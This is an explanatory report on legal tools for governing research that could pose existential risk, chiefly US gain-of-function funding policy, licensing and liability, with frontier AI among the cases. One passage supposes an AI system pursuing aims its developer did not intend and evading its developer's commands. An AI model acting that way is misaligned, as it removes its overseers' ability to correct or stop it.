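# Legal tools for governing research that could create existential risk

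## What research could threaten humanity's survival, and what can law do about it?

Some scientific and technical research carries a small chance of a disaster far larger than any ordinary accident. For example, a laboratory can alter a virus to spread more easily, and a company can train an AI system that its own engineers do not fully understand. The legal tools for governing this work include compulsory review, licences, court orders, liability for damage, insurance, criminal penalties and treaties. Lawmakers developed most of them for other hazards, such as explosives and polluting factories, and scholars disagree about how well they carry over to a hazard that could kill everyone, including those who might bring a claim.

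### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition in the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) also covers a catastrophe that leaves some survivors but no way to rebuild society. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm from which humanity might recover. There is no agreed threshold for this category. In *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, Baum and Wilson (2013) cite one proposal that requires the death of more than a quarter of humanity and another that puts the threshold somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths, or between $10 billion and $10 trillion in damage. They treat extinction as the extreme case of a global catastrophe, but lawyers have a reason to distinguish the two.

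If a pandemic killed one person in ten, courts could still hear prosecutions and order compensation, however inadequate, and parliaments could change the law. After human extinction, no one would be left to bring a claim, hear it or be compensated. Sundaram (2023) argues in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that even the best-funded insurer could not pay out after extinction, and that the same may be true of many of the worst global catastrophes. The threat of legal liability can therefore reduce existential risk only indirectly, by penalising the smaller accidents that the same carelessness would cause.

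### The research most often named

The evidence of danger is strongest for research that makes pathogens more harmful. Natural pandemics probably could not wipe out humanity. The Global Priorities Project notes that infectious disease was a listed cause of fewer than 4% of the 833 recorded plant and animal extinctions since 1500. A pathogen that kills its hosts quickly also has less time to spread. Engineering might remove that limit. Scientists have already made a form of H5N1 bird flu that travels through the air, and the natural virus killed about 60% of people with reported infections. Pathogens can also escape from laboratories. Baum and Wilson mention several SARS infections from laboratories in 2003 and an apparent escape of foot-and-mouth disease through a leaky pipe in Britain in 2007. This makes a global catastrophe credible, but extinction is less plausible because the pathogen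 would need to be extremely infectious and also kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached.

Mirror life does not exist yet. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Immune systems and microbial predators evolved to recognise the natural forms, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants unchecked and spread through the environment as an invasive species. Most antibiotics would fail against them because those drugs also target the natural forms. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few benefits of creating mirror organisms, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, including longer-lasting drugs, without them. In December 2024, 38 scientists urged in *Science* that nobody create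 a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerges that it would be safe.

It is uncertain how soon anyone could create mirror life. The WHO estimates that the capability is at least a decade away, and Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Scientists cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) estimate that doing it within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. The danger itself is inferred. Speakers at a September 2025 workshop, reported in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), pointed to a lack of evidence for assessing the threat and to differing views on how mirror cells would fare in nature. Some researchers think the alarm is premature.

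Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Some scientists would therefore stop earlier, at a mirror ribosome (ribosomes build a cell's proteins). Restraint so far is largely voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposes an international code of conduct and pledges by scientists and funders as steps toward stronger government action. The news site Ecoticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has made a nonbinding recommendation for a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American funders have said they will not pay for such work.

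Frontier AI development means training the most capable AI models. People fear that a model could help someone build a weapon, or that it could pursue aims its developer did not intend and the developer could not stop it. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that frontier AI is not yet producing frequent disasters, so nobody can estimate the risk from accident statistics. The evidence comes instead from tests of what models can do and how they behave. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that society depends heavily on developers to discover and understand these dangers. Outsiders can hardly judge how strong the case for concern is without the developers' cooperation, and the answer may change with the next model.

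High-energy physics is on the list mainly because of a public controversy. Critics claimed that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth, and some went to court. Physicists found the risk negligible. The episode still matters to lawyers because outsiders have trouble checking such a finding. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, describes a reviewer who must validate science that only a small community of experts can follow, and who therefore depends on the people under review. The disputed probability may also be impossible to quantify.

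Large-scale climate intervention usually means cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The Global Priorities Project considers only one of its known direct effects a plausible route to existential catastrophe. That effect is very rapid warming, which would follow if spraying suddenly stopped while a very thick veil of particles was in place and nobody resumed it within a few months. Good engineering and widely shared know-how might prevent that. The evidence comes from climate models, which are imperfect. A small field experiment could not cause this warming, which would require full-scale deployment, but research does bring closer a technology that one country could deploy alone.

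### Accident, misuse and loss of control

Research can cause harm by accident, as when a virus infects a laboratory worker or escapes through a drain. In such cases, the natural target for the law is the laboratory, including its building, training and choice of experiments. Inspectors can visit it, and courts can examine whether its staff took care.

Dual-use research has beneficial uses, but someone other than the researcher could also misuse its results to cause serious harm. For example, an attacker could follow a published method for enhancing a virus. Baum and Wilson noted in 2013 that customers could order custom DNA online for several thousand dollars. Criminal law already forbids such an attack, but an attacker may not fear punishment, so lawmakers also look at the journal that publishes the method and the company that sells the DNA.

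Loss of control occurs when something researchers have made causes damage without a leak or an attacker. Examples would be a mirror bacterium that multiplies in the soil and an AI system that evades its developer's commands. Containment may fail however careful everyone is, so the legal target is the developer's decision to make such a thing at all.

One project can pose a risk by more than one of these routes. A flu experiment can cause a laboratory accident and can also produce knowledge that an attacker could use. An AI company both develops models and supplies them to customers, and much of the debate over its liability concerns customers who misuse them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

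### The tools

Scientists have sometimes delayed research without being legally required to. In the 1970s, when biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms, Paul Berg of Stanford and colleagues asked their field to postpone certain experiments until a conference could discuss them, and apparently everyone complied. The 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California then agreed on guidelines that became the basis for much American regulation. Sundaram also records criticisms that only one bioethicist attended, alongside some 150 molecular biologists, and that the agenda left out biological warfare. A voluntary pause works while the field is small and willing, but it cannot bind a laboratory that refuses.

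Several legal tools operate before harm occurs. In a compulsory review, someone other than the researcher examines a project and can demand changes. Review may be a condition of public funding, in which case it binds only researchers who accept that money. A licence is permission from a public authority, and it goes further because the activity is unlawful without it, whoever pays for the work. An oversight body is an organisation with legal power to review, permit, inspect or stop research. A court can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, if a person with the right to sue persuades a judge in time.

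Liability law makes people who cause harm pay damages to their victims, and the prospect of paying is meant to change their behaviour beforehand. Insurers take on that cost in exchange for a premium, and they can charge careful clients less if they can observe the precautions those clients take. Criminal law adds the threat of prison, which can deter people who have no money to lose. Treaties bind only states, which must then impose the rules on their own researchers.

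### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability covers harm caused by an activity whether or not anyone took reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite, where the owner or the blaster must pay for an injury even after taking every sensible precaution. Courts usually apply negligence and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities.

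Strict liability and negligence can both, in principle, produce the right amount of care (Steven Shavell, *Liability for Accidents*, 2008). Suppose a laboratory spends x on precautions. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society is best off when the total expected cost, x + p(x)h, is as small as possible. Under strict liability, the laboratory pays for its precautions and for every accident, so its expected cost equals that total and it chooses the best x. Under negligence, it pays for accidents only if its precautions fall short of the level that courts require. If courts set that level correctly, meeting it costs the laboratory less than falling short, so it chooses the same x.

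Negligence and strict liability differ in how they affect the amount of risky activity. Under negligence, a careful laboratory owes nothing however many dangerous experiments it runs, so everyone else bears the risk that care cannot remove. Under strict liability, the laboratory must also pay for harm that care could not prevent, which gives it a reason to run fewer experiments. Shavell lists research and development among the kinds of behaviour that are hard to build into a negligence standard. That is a serious gap when the danger comes from doing an experiment at all. Negligence is also harder for a court to apply, because the court must determine how much care was right and how much the laboratory took, whereas under strict liability it needs to observe only the harm.

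### When to regulate beforehand

In an article that appeared in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations that decide between regulating an activity in advance and leaving it to liability:

- **Knowledge.** If the people running an activity understand its risks better than officials do, liability has the advantage, because it leaves decisions about care to them.
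- **Ability to pay.** An injurer who cannot pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter it.
- **Escape from suit.** Victims may be unable to trace the harm, or so many people may share it that nobody sues.
- **Administrative cost.** A regulator costs money every year, whereas courts have work to do only when harm occurs.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), expresses these ideas in algebra. The injurer minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of harm given that spending, q is the chance that somebody sues, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm h and the injurer's assets y. Once the harm exceeds the assets, greater harm doesn't lead the injurer to take more care. Extinction would leave nobody to sue, so q would be zero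 and liability would give the injurer no incentive to take care.

The risk to their own lives gives researchers a reason to be careful. But Baum and Wilson observe that a purely selfish person would treat a global catastrophe as no worse than her own death, which justifies far less care than the deaths of billions.

Regulation has a different weakness in the model. The regulator cannot tell how dangerous each party is, so it sets one standard to suit the average, which is too strict for safer parties and too lax for more dangerous ones. Combining regulation with liability usually does better, because liability pushes the more dangerous parties to exceed the legal minimum. But when parties' assets or the chance of suit are low enough, liability adds nothing to the effect of regulation. Faure (1998), surveying research on pollution, found that most of Shavell's considerations favoured regulation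 there too. Polluters may be insolvent, and victims may never sue when damage is widespread.

Staff at a university laboratory that wants to make a flu virus more transmissible know their equipment and habits better than any official does, which is a reason to rely on liability. They know less about how often similar laboratories have accidents, or about who might copy a published method, and a regulator can gather both kinds of information from many places. No university could compensate the victims of a pandemic, which is a strong reason to control the research in advance. Another is that the university might escape suit, because claimants might never prove where a virus started once it had crossed several borders. Inspections cost money even in years without an accident, but that expense is trivial compared with the possible harm.

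Knowledge is the hardest factor to judge for an AI company. The company understands its own models better than any agency does, which is ordinarily a good argument for liability. Ramakrishnan nevertheless calls liability inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects "actively perverse", and wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate. Liability could discourage a company from testing for dangers, because a written record of what it finds could become evidence for a future plaintiff.

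AI companies are richer than universities, but large firms can also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay all the damages they owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence of this from environmental liability. Such a firm has no reason to insure itself against damages it would never have to pay, so insurance helps only if the law requires it. Victims could probably identify the company, since few train frontier models, but it would be harder to prove that the model caused the harm rather than the criminal who used it. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reports that, by most estimates, only about half of the money awarded in tort cases (civil claims for injury) reaches them. A regulator's costs need not be large, since it would have so few companies to watch.

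*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that liability is a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives, and argues that it directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI. Ramakrishnan himself expects AI to be governed mostly by tort law while there is little regulation, and defends negligence as the main basis for liability. Much of the disagreement over whether regulation should lead depends on how AI disasters would unfold. If smaller accidents come first, with victims who can sue and companies that can pay, liability could make developers more careful before anything worse happens, but it offers little protection if the first serious failure is also the largest.

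## How does compulsory review work when it is a condition of public funding?

Many American rules on dangerous biological research are conditions of federal funding, and the usual penalty for breaking them is losing that funding. Agencies can set these conditions without waiting for Congress to pass a law, but the conditions do not apply to laboratories that take no federal money.

The main current example is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026 and released on 28 July. It bars federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires review of projects that might come close to it. It also bars federal money for life sciences research in certain countries.

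### From recombinant DNA to the 2026 policy

The first of these funding conditions followed the Asilomar meeting on recombinant (spliced) DNA. Nearly 50 years ago, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for work with such DNA. Institutions that take NIH money for this work must still follow the guidelines, and each must have a biosafety committee that reviews experiments locally. NIH (2026) describes the guidelines as a "term and condition of award". A proposed replacement would keep that legal basis and cover all biohazards, including unmodified natural disease agents. NIH published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

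Policies issued in 2012 and 2014 added a check for dual-use research. The 2014 policy required each federally funded institution to set up a committee to review certain experiments on 15 listed agents and toxins. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses earlier that year, the government paused funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the heads of funding agencies could waive the pause for work they judged "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

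Funding resumed under a 2017 framework that sent the riskiest proposals to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy meant to combine the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules, and gave agencies a year to implement it.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, just as that year ended. The order suspended federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research until "a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy" was ready, as quoted in Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025), and gave officials 120 days to write one. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the order superseded the agency's version of the 2024 policy. Gillum's *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences* (2025) said that researchers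 and biosafety staff now faced a "biosecurity policy vacuum". The replacement policy came more than ten months after its deadline of 2 September 2025.

### What the earlier reviews caught

NIH had referred only four projects to the HHS panel as of July 2025, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three went ahead after researchers changed them or removed parts, and HHS did not fund the fourth. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved agents on the dual-use list.

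Those figures do not measure how much dangerous work the panel missed. Most research on listed agents is not intended to make them more dangerous, so few of the 200 to 300 may have needed the panel's attention. Some researchers may also have changed their projects to avoid review. When staff at NIH's infectious disease institute decided that a proposal needed the higher review, the researchers could modify or drop the experiment in question instead.

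Critics instead blame the fact that the agencies paying for the research also decided what to refer. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the panel never examined coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that NIH had funded and should have referred. The 2024 policy would have left the same agencies in charge of referrals. Their judgements could also be informal. In emails that the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained through a lawsuit and reported in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, a member of an NIH committee reasoned that an experiment should be acceptable if it involved just one gene.

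An outsider could hardly tell which explanation was right. GAO found that the agencies' written procedures matched federal biosafety guidance, but it did not test whether staff followed them. It also found that HHS shared information about risk reviews with other parts of government but withheld it from the public. In 2023, GAO had asked HHS to adopt standard terms for identifying projects that needed the panel, and to explain publicly how reviewers applied their criteria. HHS had done neither by December 2025. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, gave the 2024 policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

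### Seven outcomes and a test of harm

The 2026 policy has a two-part definition. Research is dangerous gain-of-function research if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

1. making the harmful effects of a biological agent worse;
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
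3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments in medicine or farming, or better able to evade detection;
4. increasing the agent's stability, transmissibility or ability to spread;
5. altering the range of hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reconstructing an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

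The 2026 policy largely repeats the executive order's seven outcomes, which *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* traces to the earlier dual-use policies. The test of societal harm is newer, and local committees have little experience with it. In the policy's examples, a disease outbreak hospitalizes enough people to impair the health system, or an agricultural commodity suffers trade losses. Such events are far smaller than a global catastrophe, so the policy covers much research that poses no existential risk.

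It also covers many more organisms than earlier policies, which largely relied on lists. It applies to any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can cause disease or other harm in a living thing, or damage food, water, materials or natural resources. A list is easy to use because a researcher can look up the name of a virus, but nobody can list an agent that does not exist yet. Mirror bacteria, for example, do not exist yet, but a footnote to the first outcome expressly includes the "creation of mirror organisms". The footnote does not mention creating a mirror ribosome, an earlier step at which some scientists would stop the research.

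Researchers have no list to consult, so they have to predict what an experiment will do. The policy distinguishes dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government will not fund, from "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which it may fund after review. An experiment has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible and highly unlikely does not count. The ban depends on whether there is a "substantial risk", which the policy does not define. If experts estimate a one-in-twenty chance that a modified virus will spread more easily, they could reasonably call that non-trivial, but they could not tell from the policy whether it is also substantial.

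A footnote also creates uncertainty by instructing reviewers to weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and other medical countermeasures against its possible harm to society. A reviewer who values the expected benefits highly could therefore decide that a project falls outside the definition, even though the ban looks absolute in the main text.

Purely computational work is mostly exempt. A researcher may use federal money to develop biological software or design a new form of a pathogen on a computer, unless the project involves a foreign entity that the policy excludes. The other rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory. Starting review at that point is reasonable for preventing accidents, because a computer file cannot infect anyone, but it does less to prevent misuse, since someone else could make the agent from the file. For now,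 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene a group to monitor developments that combine biology and AI.

### How NIH applied a broad definition in 2025

NIH had already applied a very similar definition under the executive order. NIH (2025) announced on 18 June that it would end support for projects that met the definition and were in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend all other projects that met it. It asked researchers to check their own work by the end of June, while its staff searched the agency's grants.

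By July NIH had suspended about 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. In a letter, Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension. NIH does not appear to have published a count of projects reinstated since, and its July 2026 notice on the new policy kept the flagged research on hold.

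The tuberculosis projects show how a broad definition can cover ordinary research. Twelve of them fell under the outcome about resistance to treatment. Scientists commonly study how the bacterium survives antibiotics by looking for the genes that make it resistant, and these experiments can produce resistant bacteria. The campaigners argued that most of the projects used standard techniques to study resistance that already exists in nature, and that some were designed to weaken the bacterium. They also thought halting tuberculosis research was more dangerous than doing the experiments. Tuberculosis kills more people than any other disease caused by a single infectious agent, about 1.3 million a year by the figure they cited.

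NIH's own reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe, and Memoli overruled them. NIH defended this in a statement on X, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, saying that staff at the infectious disease institute had correctly identified projects that might fit the definition but had then "inappropriately" decided for themselves which ones did and shortened the list. NIH read the order as requiring a temporary pause for every possible match, with the final decision to be made under the future policy. That reading is defensible for an emergency measure, but it meant that projects stopped before anyone had officially decided whether they were dangerous, and the policy for deciding that was a year away.

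Supporters of tighter rules objected that the same list left out too much. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH staff responsible for virology had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting their riskiest projects. He thought the list should have included dozens of experiments on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses. What Ebright says about the staff's motive is an allegation, but the list did include almost no virology projects, which is odd for a policy prompted by fear of a pandemic virus.

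NIH could both stop safe research and overlook dangerous research because its staff had to interpret the definition project by project. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* explains that this is difficult because a reviewer needs to know how a particular microbe causes disease and what the altered component does, and must then predict how the modified version would behave in a natural host. Both researchers and NIH's policy office reportedly struggled to apply the criteria consistently.

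Scientific societies also objected. The American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations, complaining of "arbitrary research suspensions" and saying the work was already highly scrutinised (ASM, 2025). Grantees of the Department of Agriculture had reported similar problems.

### Objections to the 2026 policy

Microbiologists had hoped for a narrower final policy. ASM (2026) objected that the definitions were still broad, that the line between banned and reviewable research was ambiguous, and that shutting down so much research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Some people who favour stricter rules share the concern about vagueness. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch predicts that agencies could implement the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive".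 Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general.

The administration replies that some experiments are too dangerous to fund at all, an argument NIH director Jay Bhattacharya made in a newspaper article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). In his official statement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. In a release quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, HHS adds that the government will keep supporting research that develops vaccines, treatments and diagnostics.

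Part of this dispute is about how useful the research is, and the evidence is mixed. GAO interviewed eight experts chosen for their range of views. Seven said that such research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them thought the advances were only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments for particular viruses. Seven also accepted that it carries risks of accident or misuse. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from the research, although one expert was convinced that COVID-19 had. Given this evidence, banning the most dangerous experiments might do little harm to medicine, but nothing in it supports stopping routine tuberculosis research.

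### The review, step by step

Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator (the scientist who leads the project) must decide whether the work meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. A designated official at the university or other institution then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. If the investigator submits a negative attestation, stating that the work meets neither definition, in most cases no one will consider the question closely again unless the funding agency disagrees or an auditor picks the file.

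If the answer may be "yes", the researcher takes the project to the institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant scientific expertise and no conflict of interest in the project. The government encourages, but does not require, institutions to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee. The researcher and the committee write an initial analysis of risks and benefits, which must consider harm to society, and submit it with the proposal.

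The funding agency reads the attestations for proposals it is considering and looks for dangerous projects that the applicants missed. If it is interested in funding a project that may involve dangerous gain-of-function research, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure no such research takes place. It may also include tighter limits on physical access to the laboratory, better cybersecurity and advance notice to journals. Extra safety equipment is not enough, because the purpose is to keep the project out of the banned category.

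These documents go to a single review body for the whole federal government, which the policy calls the independent third-party review body. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, ethics, national security and law enforcement. They must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must provide their names. It should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", and it must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. Agencies can request a faster review, normally within 30 days, for work that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. The policy has no express waiver like the one in the 2014 pause.

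A single body could prevent a repeat of the inconsistency of 2025, when officials reached different conclusions about the same grants. It would also give outsiders a public record to examine. Its independence is less clear, because the funding agencies set it up, decide which proposals to send it, and make the final funding decisions. Bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would instead create a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board by statute.

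Some infection-control specialists doubt that another reviewer is needed. Brenna Doran, for example, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what specific gap the new committee would fill. The HHS panel's record suggests that the gap in the old system was the lack of an outside check on projects that agencies failed to refer. The new committee can fill that gap only if it examines negative attestations as well as the cases agencies refer.

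Review continues after the research is funded. At least once a year, the institution's committee must check that the researcher is following the mitigation plan and that the plan still fits the work. The funding agency must approve any changes to the plan. Research can also become more dangerous unexpectedly. For example, a mutation introduced to study how a virus enters cells might make the virus more transmissible. If funded research may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The investigator must also halt and report previously unreviewed work that begins to look as if it might qualify, but the 24-hour limit does not apply to that report.

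### What happens to those who break the rules

The basic sanction is for the agency to suspend, withhold or end a grant. A researcher or institution that violates the policy may also become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies may treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own, which gives a university a strong reason to supervise its staff. A five-year ban could be ruinous for a university with a large medical school. It would also end much research unrelated to the violation, so agencies may be reluctant to impose it.

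Deliberately giving a false negative attestation can trigger these penalties, but so can an honest failure to recognise and report that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous. In that respect they can work more like strict liability than negligence. ASM considers the penalty high given how broad the definitions are. Fear of it might lead researchers to report every doubtful case, which would be good for safety but could overwhelm the reviewers, or to give up studying dangerous pathogens.

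A dishonest attestation can also lead to liability under the False Claims Act, a federal statute against defrauding the government. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but not honest misjudgement. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, so a laboratory member who knows an attestation was false has a financial reason to report it.

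The claimant must also show that the falsehood was material, meaning roughly that it could influence the government's decision to pay. The policy therefore requires agencies to have each recipient confirm that compliance is material to payment. That wording helps the government but is not decisive, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. A court would also consider, for instance, whether agencies usually keep paying when they know of similar violations.

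Audits are the main way to discover a false attestation if nobody reports it. The review body may randomly examine up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but it could examine far fewer. At the full rate, a single false attestation would have a 75% chance of not being examined, and someone who made four in a year would have about a 68% chance of having at least one examined (1 − 0.75⁴). Auditors who examine a false attestation may still miss the problem if they see only the paperwork and the proposal has left out the experiment that matters.

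### One experiment under three funders

Suppose a virologist wants to find out which mutations would let a strain of bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people. The experiment appears to fit both parts of the definition, because it aims to increase transmissibility and an escaped virus could overwhelm hospitals.

If the virologist applies for a federal grant, the government may not fund the experiment. She must attest to what the experiment is, and her institution must certify the application. If she redesigned the project so that it no longer risked producing a more transmissible virus, it might qualify as a potential case and go through the whole review. Once funded, she would have annual checks and a duty to halt and report. She and the university could both lose their funding for a false attestation.

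If a private foundation instead pays for the original experiment at the same university, which receives federal grants for other life sciences research, the ban no longer applies, because it covers only federal support. The university must still check whether the project meets the definitions, have a system for identifying such work, and report it once a year to its main federal life sciences funder. The government "strongly" encourages the university to assess the risks and to have procedures for stopping dangerous gain-of-function research. But the project does not go to the federal review body, and an experiment that takes a few months could be over before the annual report is due. The university could lose its federal funding if it failed to report the experiment, but running and reporting it properly would not breach the federal ban. A cautious university might forbid the work under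 its own rules.

Finally, if a company has no federal money and does the experiment in its own laboratory, it need not attest, report or submit to a review under this policy. The government only encourages it to adopt equivalent procedures and warns that failing to do so may affect its later eligibility for federal grants and contracts. That warning means little to a company that never intends to apply for them. Other laws may still apply, including the rules on possessing listed pathogens.

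The virus would be equally dangerous in all three laboratories, but the controls are weaker where there is less federal funding. A ban on federal funding could make matters worse if it moved an experiment to a place where officials know less about it. In the policy's first footnote, the U.S. Government acknowledges that "additional statutory action is required" to stop such research by all American entities. An interagency working group is to explore further rules or legislation, including for privately funded research. GAO has separately recommended that one federal entity assess the combined risks of the country's high-containment laboratories, including private work, but nobody had carried out that recommendation by December 2025.

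### The deadlines of October and November 2026

The policy gave agencies 90 days from 20 July 2026, until 18 October, to establish the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance for institutions. The guidance deadline is somewhat unclear, because the policy's opening section allows 180 days, until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day period, as does Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), a summary for biologists' societies. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

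As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced either the review body or NIH's guidance, so it probably missed both deadlines, though agencies may have done work they have not made public. Universities have had to interpret the policy for themselves. In late November, the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page gave a contact address for the university's review committee but mentioned no agency guidance. It described the federal review body as the "sponsor's own", although the policy creates one body for all sponsors. Its summary of the ban also left out the test of societal harm, so almost any experiment that alters the host range of a plant virus would seem ineligible for federal money.

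The delay matters most to researchers whose projects NIH flagged in 2025. The suspension under the executive order lasts until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists, and NIH cannot process the paused projects under the new rules before then. Some tuberculosis researchers have therefore waited well over a year for a decision on whether their work is dangerous, while a privately funded laboratory could have continued the same experiments.

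## Can the law license dangerous research whoever pays for it?

A company that takes no federal money can ignore most of the July 2026 US policy. A licensing statute would still bind that company, because a court could fine or imprison anyone in the territory who worked without a licence. Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, objected that American policy left the government "in the dark" about privately funded work on potential pandemic pathogens. In 2016, a federal advisory board had recommended overseeing all such work, whoever paid for it.

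Canada, the United States, Israel and China all license some work with dangerous microbes. Their laws differ in whether a laboratory needs permission to possess a microbe, to run a facility or to do a particular experiment. Officials may license a laboratory to possess a microbe without ever reviewing its experiments.

### Four licensing laws

Canada has the broadest rule on possession. With some exemptions, its *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) bars anyone from knowingly possessing, using, producing, storing or transferring a human pathogen without a licence from the Minister of Health. To grant a licence, the Minister must believe that the work poses "no undue risk" to the public. The Act covers microbes in Risk Groups 2 to 4. Those in Group 2 can cause serious disease but are unlikely to, while those in Group 4 spread easily, are likely to cause serious disease and usually have no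 effective treatment.

Work with a microbe can require a licence even if the microbe is not on the Minister's public registry of pathogens. The Act also covers synthetic versions of pathogens. A scientist who makes a pathogen by accident during otherwise lawful work must tell the Minister without delay, then destroy it or send it to a licensed facility. Parliament amended the Act in March 2026. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026) lists tighter security screening and a lower threshold for reporting incidents among the changes.

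The American rules apply only to listed microbes and toxins, known as select agents. They rest on two statutes from 2002, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act and the Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act (Federal Select Agent Program, *Report to Congress*, 2021). Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a select agent must register, which amounts to getting a licence. The list includes anthrax and highly pathogenic bird flu, but not SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19.

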